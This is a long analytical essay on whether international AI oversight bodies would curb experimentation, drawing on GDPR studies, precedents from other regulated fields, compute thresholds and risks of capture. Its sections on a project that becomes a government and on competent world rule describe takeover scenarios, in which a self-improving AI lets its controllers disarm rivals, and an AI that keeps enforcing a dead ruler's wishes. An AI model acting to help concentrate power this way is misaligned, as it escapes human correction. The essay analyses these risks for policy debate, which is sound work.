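A permissive person and a cautious person could therefore agree about the value of experiments and still reach opposite conclusions. There are also options between one try and ten, and each additional try adds less benefit than the one before. Five tries score 1.16 on average, which is three-quarters of the benefit of ten for about half the risk.

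Whether a mistake can be undone can matter as much as how likely it is. Suppose the harm would total 100 if it lasted 20 years. At a 1% chance per try, that is far above the limit of 18, so one try is better than ten. If people could repair the damage after one year, the harm would total about 5, and ten tries would be better. How widely the harm spreads also matters. If a bad policy hurts only the country that tries it, the other nine can learn from the accident, but if all ten copy the same bad policy, they are all hurt.

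The same reasoning applies to AI systems, but with many more tries. If every new system carried a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of releasing a thousand without one would be about 1 in 23,000. Developers have released far more than a thousand without such a disaster, so the risk from an ordinary system must be much lower, and requiring permission for each one would sacrifice a lot for very little benefit. But that record is poor evidence about a model more capable than any before it. The case for oversight is therefore strongest where experiments are few and each one goes beyond what has been tested before.

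Rules can also be hard to undo. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that "regulation invites path dependency". He meant that early rules set companies and officials on a course that is hard to leave later. Such rules might, for instance, discourage open-weight models, which could turn out to be a good protection against very powerful AI companies. Ball conceded that open models could also turn out to be terrible, and that nobody knows enough yet to say which.

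Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, after models that reason step by step had impressed him. His change of mind shows the value of being able to try again. A legislature can rewrite a failed bill within a year, while a treaty among a hundred countries could take a decade to amend. But Ball also thinks low-probability catastrophes are the risks governments are best placed to deal with, so he objects more to early and ambitious rules than to oversight itself.

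### How narrow could the mandate be?

Supporters of a transnational body can answer that it need not regulate most experiments. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written for the congressional debates of 2023, argues that starting with the risk of extinction helps to prevent overregulation, because lawmakers address the worst harms first and add other rules only where needed. Walker (2026), writing for Google in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, proposes a similar division, in which an independent organisation would set safety standards for frontier models and existing laws, adapted where necessary, would cover ordinary applications. Both proposals are for the United States, and Google has an obvious interest in the result, but an international body could make the same distinction.

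How much research a transnational body restricted would depend on how much computation a training run could use before the rules applied. A university with a hundred chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 32 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. The draft treaty against superintelligence requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations, which the same university could reach in 28 hours. A critic could fairly say that the treaty would cover a lot of ordinary research.

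Critics also reply that a body that begins with a few dangerous models may find reasons to supervise more. As algorithms improve, it will have to lower a compute threshold to keep covering the same capabilities. Delays would also affect companies it doesn't regulate. If 10,000 companies are waiting to build products on a new model and its approval takes three months longer than expected, all of them are held up. CSIS itself warns about rules that protect established companies, and notes that many of the companies that will transform AI may not exist yet. The licence requirement would first apply to such a company just as it became a serious competitor.

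A narrow mandate therefore protects small research projects and everyday uses fairly well, as long as the threshold stays high, but it protects frontier developers and their customers much less.

### One standard, or a race to the lowest

Supporters also argue that a common standard can leave more money for experiments. Suppose a safety evaluation costs $500,000 and 30 countries each require their own. A start-up would have to pay $15 million to sell in all of them, which might be most of its funding. If the countries accepted a single evaluation, the start-up could spend $14.5 million of that on research.

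Some opponents of regulation already make part of this argument. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* criticises American states for replacing permissionless innovation, one after another, with broad compliance duties. But it recommends targeted laws against specific abuses, and a global standard might not be as light. If the common evaluation costs $3 million, and only five countries would otherwise have required the $500,000 evaluation each, the start-up pays more under the common standard. Countries could also keep their own rules but recognise each other's tests, which would save much of the money and still allow the rules to be compared.

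The strongest reply to Hanson is that separate governments may converge even without a global body, and on rules that are too weak. Chatham House describes how rivalry between the United States and China blocks enforceable agreements and does little to slow potentially destabilising models.

An invented example shows how two countries could end up with an outcome neither wants. If both require careful testing before release, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 0. If only one does, developers move to the other, so the country that requires testing loses 2 and the other gains 5. Each country does better by dropping the requirement whatever the other decides, since 5 is more than 3 and 0 is more than −2. Both therefore drop it and gain 0, and nobody learns how well careful testing works. A shared minimum standard would allow them to try it.

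Critics can point out that the race has not eliminated strict rules. The European Union and California both adopted demanding laws while competing jurisdictions held back, and the leading developers still sell in Europe and train models in California. Access to a large market is valuable enough to keep developers there. A small country has a less valuable market to offer, so the race probably restricts its choices more.

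A common rule that sets a minimum leaves more room for experimentation than a uniform rule, because it excludes only the weakest options and lets each country add its own requirements. But if Hanson is right about how officials avoid blame, most would adopt the minimum and stop there, since nobody could criticise them for following the world standard.

### What happens after an accident

Oversight might protect experimentation by preventing accidents that lead to panic. A reader who disagreed with Hanson's post attributed most regulation to disasters, after which victims' families and their lawyers press politicians to act. In a mild example involving AI, one reported jailbreak in June 2026 led the American government to suspend two models for 18 days.

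Suppose an international body delays each frontier model by two months, while a major accident would lead governments to stop frontier development for five years. Counting only lost time, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of such an accident by more than 2 in 60, or about 3 percentage points per model. Nobody knows whether a real body could achieve this, and it would be impossible if the chance of an accident was only 1% to begin with.

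A good reply to Hanson's critics is that a world regulator would face less pressure than a national one not to overreact. Any regulator may go too far, because the public blames officials for a catastrophe they failed to prevent but rarely for a medicine that nobody invented. A national regulator at least faces some pressure from neighbouring countries. If France bans a system after an accident and Spain allows it, the French can see after a few years whether Spain was reckless or sensible. If a world regulator overreacted to the same accident, there would be no country outside its rules to compare with.

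### Which experiments each body would stop

The objection applies very unevenly to the proposed bodies:

| Body | Experiments with AI systems | Experiments with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | None stopped | None stopped; published comparisons could make them more useful |
| Certifier of states | National licences delay or block some large training runs | States can add to the minimum but cannot go below it |
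| Inspectorate | None stopped by inspection alone, though developers may fear for their secrets | States keep their own rules but must all accept declarations and visits |
| Joint laboratory without a monopoly | Some added, using shared money and chips | None stopped |
| Joint project with a monopoly | All rival work on frontier AI stopped | Members must all outlaw the same work |
| Prohibition treaty | Large training runs and some research stopped | Members must all enforce the same limits |

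A panel could still do some harm if it turned a premature scientific consensus into the kind of fashion Hanson describes, but governments would remain free to ignore it. Inspection is a moderate burden for the few companies with very large data centres. It starts to restrict experiments when states attach limits to it, and those limits deserve most of the scrutiny.

Certification puts both kinds of experiment at some risk, because licences could slow new developers and a high minimum standard would leave countries with few differences in their rules to compare. Yet certification would preserve more variety in the rules than any other proposal that restricts frontier training, since each country would write its own law and could be stricter than the rest. Members would learn more if a few could test a lighter version of certification under supervision, with a fixed date for reviewing the results.

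The objection that a transnational body would curb experimentation applies fully if the body has a monopoly on frontier AI development or prohibits it. Developers could not try rival frontier systems, member countries could not try permissive rules, and there might be no countries outside the body to compare them with. Only a substantial chance of very large and irreversible harm could justify that loss, and people who put the chance at one in ten thousand have good reason to reject either arrangement.

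## What does the record of regulation in other fields show?

Economists have measured what happened to new products, investment and patents when governments regulated other fields. Their best-studied case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018 and applies to any company that handles EU residents' data. International rules have also governed several risky technologies for decades. The history of those rules shows whether the international body or its member states imposed most of the restrictions, and whether anyone loosened the rules when the danger turned out to be small.

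### Apps after the GDPR

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter before the GDPR took effect, compared with 600,000 in the quarter when it did. About a third of all apps left the store around that time, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

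The apps that left had only about 3.3% of total usage, so users lost little when they went. The missing new apps matter more because developers could not tell which would succeed. Before the law, about 200,000 new apps arrived each quarter, and roughly 5% of them, or 10,000, reached 100,000 installations within a year. The number of successful apps then fell by 40%, which would leave about 6,000. If developers could have predicted success, the law would mainly have deterred flops, and nearly all 10,000 would still have appeared. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from apps. Their model assumes that the missing apps would have been as good on average as the rest.

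The figure for apps that left Google's store is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google began clearing out outdated apps in 2018, for the first time in ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the privacy law took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues could not find a control group, because the law affected developers everywhere. In the following year, 42.1% of EU developers' apps left the store, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Either the law's worldwide reach or a worldwide clean-up by Google could explain that pattern.

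The fall in new apps is harder to blame on Google, since Apple's store also received about half as many as before. But the decline began in both stores before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues think developers were anticipating the law, though a maturing market could also explain the early decline. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so it may understate the effect.

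Even if the GDPR caused the whole decline, that would be weak evidence about the effects of a body that covers only frontier AI. The privacy law imposed costs on a huge number of small developers, many of whose apps earned almost nothing, whereas a frontier regulator would deal with a few companies that spend billions. The study is a better guide to what might happen if the regulator also imposed duties on everyone who builds a product with a frontier model.

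### Venture capital after the same law

In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in Europe with those elsewhere between January 2014 and April 2019. After the law took effect, monthly deals for European start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to those for American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The fall was 31% for companies that relied more on data and 30.3% for those less than about three years old. It was largest in the first six months, and some of it lasted through the next six.

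A fall measured relative to another region can exaggerate what Europe lost. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and a European law leads investors to move ten deals from Europe to the United States. Europe now has 90 and the United States 110, so Europe is 18% behind, although it lost only 10% of its deals and the combined total did not change. A global rule could still reduce the total, but it would leave investors with no unregulated region to move to, so the 26.1% fall may include some diversion that a global rule would not cause.

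Europe might also have had a bad year for unrelated reasons. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing industries that depend heavily on data with others, in both Europe and the United States, before and after the law. A general European slump would affect both groups of industries and largely cancel out. Funding rounds with American investors but no EU investors showed a relative decline of 19.2%. This is stronger evidence that the privacy law itself deterred some investors, though it covers only one kind of deal and ends in 2019.

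None of these figures measures inventions. A start-up that fails to raise money might have produced nothing useful, or might have become the next large competitor. For frontier AI, the most worrying result is that the youngest companies had one of the largest falls. If a licensing body deterred investors from funding newcomers but not companies that already had customers and lawyers, it would make the industry more concentrated.

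### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other things. *The impact of regulation on innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below this threshold were unusually unlikely to innovate, as measured by patents. The data covered 182,347 firms, according to *Regulation and Innovation*, a summary by the Brazilian institute IDP.

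Firms with 49 employees might differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules, so the economists also looked at what happened when a firm's export markets grew. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. This makes it more likely that they were avoiding growth because of the rules.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model to estimate that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.7%, as much as a 2.6% tax on profits would, and cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions more than the dip at 49 employees does. In an article for ThePrint, Aghion and colleagues stress that they estimated only the costs, and that the rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

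The French rules reduced incremental patents but not radical ones. A firm about to cross the threshold had a reason to attempt something big enough to justify the extra burden. Patents also shifted toward labour-saving technology. A compute threshold might similarly encourage developers to train models with less compute, which would lower their costs but also let more capable models avoid the rules. The leading developers would already be above the threshold, so the equivalent of the French dip would appear among the smaller companies trying to catch up.

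### Supervised trials in Britain

Regulation can also help companies experiment. A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one in 2015. Companies apply with a new product that is likely to benefit consumers. The regulator assigns each successful applicant a case officer, who helps plan the test and explains the law. After six months the company reports its results and often applies for full permission to operate.

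*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, studied the 118 financial technology firms that entered the sandbox in its first five rounds. Firms that had entered raised about 15% more capital, or roughly $700,000, than firms that would enter later. The difference was almost the same when participants were compared with similar firms that never took part. A later version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, adds that participants were more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

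The regulator chose which firms to admit, so the participants may have been better in ways that don't appear in the data. Comparing them with later entrants reduces this problem, since the regulator eventually chose those firms too. Cornelli and colleagues found that the effect was strongest in the first two quarters, which suggests that investors treated admission as a stamp of approval. But investors might have moved money from equally good firms that had not applied, so the comparison can't show whether the sandbox increased investment overall. The study was also done too early to measure whether consumers benefited or financial risks grew.

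Companies whose chief executives had a legal background gained less, probably because they needed less help with the rules. By the same reasoning, Google or OpenAI would gain little from a case officer, while a new developer might gain a lot. The tests would be less safe for frontier AI. A payment company that tries its product on 500 people can usually compensate all of them if something goes wrong, but a frontier model could do serious damage through a single user, or before it had any customers.

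### What international bodies left to national regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency does not license reactors or research, so national governments have imposed many of the restrictions. President Jimmy Carter halted commercial reprocessing of spent fuel in the United States in 1977 because he feared that other countries would follow the American example and use the plutonium for weapons. Ronald Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, but no company opened a commercial plant in the decades that followed. The agency made its checks stricter in the 1990s, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. It has since reduced routine inspections in countries that give it wider access and have a good record.

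An AI inspectorate could loosen its checks country by country in the same way, without deciding that the technology itself was safe, but it would face continuing pressure to tighten those checks as algorithms improved.

The International Civil Aviation Organization likewise leaves most decisions to others. A country that can't or won't meet an ICAO standard can notify the organization of the difference, and national and European regulators decide whether a new aircraft may fly. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the United States followed two days later. American regulators let it return in November 2020, and European regulators did so in January 2021 after their own review. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights only in January 2023. Countries with common standards could therefore still disagree about a product and observe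 the results of each other's decisions.

Aviation regulators have loosened rules when they had good evidence. American rules once kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, the regulator allowed approved airlines 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, and the international organisation revised its standards too. But the American ban on civil supersonic flight over land, adopted in 1973 because of noise, had lasted half a century without a treaty to protect it when President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

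Regulators could let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from the nearest airport because engines had run for millions of hours and airlines had recorded their failures. A similar approach could work for common failures of AI agents, such as deleting the wrong file, but it would work poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened.

Drug testing can be used to compare voluntary and binding rules. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States created what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. It writes guidelines on how to test medicines, and national regulators decide whether to adopt them and whether a trial may begin. The council has often reduced duplicate work. For example, companies once routinely ran separate long-term cancer studies in rats and mice, but a 1997 guideline let them replace one of the two with a shorter study. In 2022 the council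 described when existing evidence could make the two-year rat study unnecessary.

The European Union took a more binding approach. A directive that applied from 2004 required every member state to authorise clinical trials under common principles, but states interpreted it differently, and researchers had to deal with each state separately. Trial applications fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011. The European Commission considered the directive partly responsible and proposed a replacement in 2012, but the new regulation did not apply until January 2022. An AI body could share test methods much as the drug council does and leave approval to its members. If it made the methods binding, it would need a faster way to correct mistakes than the EU had.

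The rules on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, loosened much faster. In July 1974 American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, because they feared altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines that required stricter laboratory security for experiments thought to be more dangerous. Britain and other countries adopted their own rules, and no international body had authority over the work.

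The NIH guidelines obstructed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to produce insulin using human genetic material took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England, because it had no suitable one at home. Its rivals at Genentech and the City of Hope hospital used synthetic DNA, which faced lighter rules, and succeeded first. Tests and expert reviews found that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years of issuing them, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its advance approval.

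The NIH could relax its recombinant DNA guidelines quickly because they were conditions of its grants. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 but passed none, and a statute might have lasted much longer. This is good evidence for giving an AI body rules that it can relax without renegotiating a treaty. However, biologists could study a weakened bacterium and apply the result to thousands of later experiments, whereas a reassuring test of one AI model may not apply to a more capable successor. The NIH also had leverage over scientists who needed its grants, while frontier AI developers rely on private money.

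### The EU AI Act so far

The closest existing comparison is the EU AI Act, but the Commission has enforced its rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), all developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, and developers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as loss of control. Studying the Act's effects as researchers have studied the GDPR's would need several years of data from before and after enforcement began.

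Companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe, but often because of privacy or competition law rather than AI-specific rules. Meta said in 2024 that it would not release its models that handle images as well as text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A major issue was whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' posts. Its April 2025 licence for Llama 4 still did not give companies and individuals based in the EU the rights to such models. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, for delays to several AI features. These delays were real, but the explanations came from companies that wanted the laws changed.

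The published compliance costs are mostly forecasts. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk AI system, worth about €170,000, would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's value. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the act's main duties because they considered the rules unclear and burdensome. Neither the estimate nor the letter measures what companies have spent to comply, and nobody can yet measure the full cost for high-risk systems because those duties have not begun.

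The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. Those for systems such as ones that screen job applicants were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI inside regulated products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready, whereas the DNA guidelines were relaxed after evidence that the danger was small. The amendments that delayed the rules also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026, Help Net Security reports.

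The delay at least shows that a binding cross-border law can change before it does much damage. But companies that prepared for the original date spent money early and may hesitate to do so again. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for continual experimentation and regulatory learning, and argues that this makes the Act less stable. Investors may dislike that instability even when the eventual rules are lighter. A global body would find such a change harder than the EU did, because its members would have no common parliament.

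The AI Act also requires each member state to set up a sandbox, but these are late too, and the deadline has moved from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. New rules let small companies and start-ups take part for free, the Greek business site Newmoney reports. An applicant must show that its system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially. Spain started early and selected 12 systems for a pilot in 2025. The Czech standards agency has been asking companies what they would want from a sandbox and whether they would use one, according to Computertrends' *Ovlivněte podobu regulatorního AI sandboxu v Česku*. Participants there will still have to obey the law and formally declare that their systems comply.

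The available evidence shows no measured benefit from these sandboxes comparable to the British result. On 9 September 2026 the Commission also proposed a recommendation on how member states should run sandboxes of all kinds. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as an attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. Because the recommendation would not be binding, Spain and the Czech Republic could run their schemes differently, and officials elsewhere could copy whichever worked better.

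## Could an oversight body itself hold too much power?

Spain and the Czech Republic can run different sandboxes because neither has authority over the other. A body with authority over both would be harder to correct. Critics of transnational oversight worry that a company or a great power would capture it, that no electorate could remove its leaders, that its mandate would keep widening, and that its mistakes would apply everywhere at once. How much harm these faults could do depends on the body's powers. Governments can ignore a scientific panel, so it could do little harm even with all of them, whereas any one of them could lead a joint project with a monopoly on frontier AI to do enormous harm.

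### Capture by a company or a great power

Regulatory capture, when a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates or one powerful member state, can happen without bribery. An AI inspectorate would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the developers or may want to later. If one company had the only good test for a dangerous ability, the inspectorate would probably adopt it, and the company's rivals would have to adapt to a test they didn't help write.

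Companies can also gain influence through small member states. A private company in Virginia manages the Marshall Islands' shipping register, one of the largest in the world, and the company's staff have represented the country at the International Maritime Organization. A government without AI specialists might accept similar help from an AI developer.

A great power can dominate a body in which it has only one vote. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy their chemical weapons, unanimously re-elected its director-general, José Bustani, in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have led to inspections there while the US government was considering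 war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back. The director of an AI inspectorate would depend on the United States even more, because most of the sites to inspect are there.

Still, the OPCW did its main job, and by July 2023 it had verified the destruction of every chemical stockpile its members had declared, including the American one. Companies can capture national regulators too, and other governments can at least object when a company gains too much influence over an international body. That protection would be weaker if the body replaced national regulators instead of adding to them, because a company would then have to win over only one institution.

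### Leaders whom nobody can vote out

A Kenyan voter helps elect a president, who appoints a minister, who instructs a diplomat, who has one vote among many on the board that chooses the oversight body's director. Few Kenyans would change their vote because of a decision by that director. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that a world government would worsen voters' ignorance of policy, and that people it harmed could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. An AI inspectorate would have much less power than a world government, but a developer it treated unfairly would also be unable to escape by moving.

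People often can't sue an international organisation. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims sued in New York, but the courts dismissed the case because the UN has legal immunity. An AI oversight body with the same immunity could ruin a company by mistake and not have to compensate it.

An oversight body far removed from voters can still be held accountable. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole European Commission by a two-thirds vote, and in March 1999 the Commission resigned after a report on fraud and favouritism made its dismissal likely. An AI oversight body could have a similar assembly, though the United States and China would have to agree on what counts as an elected representative. Even without an oversight body, most of the world's people already live with decisions by AI companies and a foreign government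 that they can't vote out.

### A project that becomes a government

The lack of an electorate matters most if the body builds AI itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note its author describes as closer to work in progress, considers what happens if the first project to build artificial general intelligence keeps control of it. The project has to decide what instructions the AI follows, and the obvious choice is to give its own board final authority. If the AI then improves itself very quickly, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. The board would then become a world government without anyone having decided to create one, and only the board could decide whether to hand power back.

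Whether an AI project could gain too much power depends on how fast AI improves, how long that improvement lasts, and whether the project needs outside suppliers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to gain that much power, because its government could take it over. Forethought still prefers a project led by several democratic governments, because if one turned authoritarian, the others could resist.

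But Forethought points out that such a coalition would have more military power than a single country, might include the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer outsiders able to threaten it. Adding members therefore makes it harder for anyone inside the coalition to seize control, but also harder for outsiders to resist if someone does. The protection against a takeover from within depends on whether the smaller members would oppose the largest one, and allies who rely on it for defence might not.

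Forethought defends leaving most of the world out of the coalition partly with arithmetic. Moving from one ruler to the representatives of 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This is a reasonable argument that autocracy is the worst outcome. But if India or Nigeria were left out, it would not persuade people there that they should have no vote, and the same arithmetic could justify shrinking the coalition to a single large democracy.

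### A mandate that widens

An inspectorate could extend its reach a long way without anyone in it wanting more power. Suppose it oversees training runs above 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After four years a developer needs only

10²⁶ ÷ 3⁴ = 10²⁶ ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

If the inspectorate exists because models with that capability are dangerous, it has to lower its compute threshold by a factor of 81. A company with 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would have needed about eight years to reach the old threshold but would reach the new one in five weeks. The inspectorate would therefore have to oversee many companies that it used to ignore.

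Estimates of the yearly improvement vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put it at two- to sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though one step relies on only two families of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests and gives a central estimate of sixfold, within a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Its estimate rises to about ninefold when only the most efficient models are included. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold.

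Because the improvement compounds, these differences matter a great deal after four years. The times below again assume 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip, which is less than half of an H100's theoretical maximum:

| Yearly improvement | Threshold after four years | Time for sixteen H100 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | About 500 years |
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10^24 | 31 years |
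| Threefold | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6 years |
| Sixfold | 7.7 × 10^22 | 20 weeks |
| Ninefold | 1.5 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| Sixtyfold | 7.7 × 10^18 | 20 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend. But at a sixfold improvement, equipment that cost about $500,000 in 2025 would be enough, and thousands of companies and universities could afford it.

Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments and finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: a new type of neural network, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at large scale. If that is still true, a developer with few chips gains less from new methods than a leading company does, and the threshold could fall more slowly.

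The inspectorate might also raise its threshold. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year, so a body concerned only with the very largest models could set its threshold at 6 × 10^28 operations after four years. That is about 50,000 times higher than a threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability. The choice between the two thresholds depends on whether a capability that is dangerous now will still be dangerous then. Companies may have fixed the software flaws that today's models can exploit, but a virus that a model helped to design would be just as deadly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly suggests that a threshold below the frontier might make sense if society adapts too slowly.

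Someone also has to decide when the threshold changes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that a formula could lower it as models do better on standard tests. This would prevent officials from choosing a threshold to hurt a particular company, but it could bring hundreds of new developers under the rules without a vote. *Taking control* (2023) would let MAGIC, the proposed consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, set and update the limit for everyone else, which means it could outlaw a competitor by changing that limit.

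A capability threshold would let the body ignore cheap models that can't do anything dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* predicts that the range of regulated models will narrow as officials learn which ones are safe. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing every small model would be expensive. *Training Compute Thresholds* therefore recommends using compute to decide which models to examine and capability tests to decide what their developers must do. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, because a developer above the compute threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. If 200 developers crossed a lowered threshold and tests cleared 190 of them, only ten would face the expensive duties, though all 200 would have to report to the body.

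Capability thresholds also give officials more discretion than operation counts, which don't depend on a model's politics. If the list of dangerous abilities grew from making viruses to include persuading voters, a government could use it against an opposition party's chatbot.

Lowering the threshold might not be enough. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, says they could ask internet providers to look for signs that a model is being trained across many sites. They might also track and interview researchers, as under the draft treaty against superintelligence. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, governments would have to monitor how people used AI chips, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few. He thinks limiting compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip could train such a model.

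Barnett sees this as a reason to act early. Limiting training so that dangerous models are never built would be less intrusive than searching for every copy later. His argument is consistent, but it would require governments to accept strict controls before anyone has shown that dangerous models are coming.

### Fewer hands and weaker defences

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from falling training costs. They expect nonproliferation, their term for trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, to require "increasingly draconian measures" and still fail. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to limit and recover from harm, whoever causes it.

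Restricting AI to a few organisations can weaken those defences. If thousands of products rely on one licensed model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers can study the model, and governments may neglect other protections because they trust the limits on access. If someone then leaks the weights or finds a cheaper way to train, hospitals that have never faced such an attack suddenly have to cope with it.

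*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a Knight First Amendment Institute follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a precedent from computer security. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. The US government once restricted encryption software for fear that it would help criminals. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

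They admit that early computer attacks did great damage before defences improved, and that restricting access to a new model may help in the short run. A school or a rural hospital can't fix its software in a week, so a few months' delay could be useful if governments spent the time on repairs. The argument is also weak against an inspectorate that checks declarations but lets anyone train a model. It is much stronger against a monopoly, which would prevent most defenders from building the best tools themselves.

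### Mistakes with no rival to expose them

When countries share a single set of rules, they have less chance to learn from one another. A powerful world authority might also survive even if it did harm. In an early Overcoming Bias post, Robin Hanson argued that a world government could preserve itself in this way because it would have no outside enemies. He also expected the first attempt at one to promise too much, inspire little loyalty and collapse, after which many people would vow never to try again.

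Hanson later decided that this was too reassuring. His Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt* considers futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals while betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. If futarchy worked, governments could manage far larger areas well. A world government with the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping residents happy might then be very good at blocking rivals, even as humanity slowly dwindled toward extinction. Incompetence would no longer help protect people from such a government. An oversight body that used AI to become more competent would raise a similar problem, because it would be better at both preventing disasters and keeping power.

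In a 2005 post on the economics site Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that freer rival countries weaken totalitarian regimes. Such regimes need successors who believe in the system, and both the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao became less extreme. While freer countries exist, a regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and some of those leaders stop believing in the system. A world government would remove that influence. Caplan also fears any technology that solves the problem of succession. An AI system that kept enforcing a dead ruler's wishes would be such a technology.

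In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance at 5% that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century. He calls the figure a guess, and he has never lost sleep over the risk. But he warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for creating such a government.

Both writers are discussing world governments, and an inspectorate with a few hundred staff is very different from a government with police and soldiers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 without starting to become one. The writers' warnings apply better to a joint project with a monopoly, or to a prohibition that members enforce by bombing data centres.

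### Bostrom's case for stronger control

The main argument for accepting a powerful authority despite these dangers comes from Bostrom (2019). His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless states become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever discovers it.

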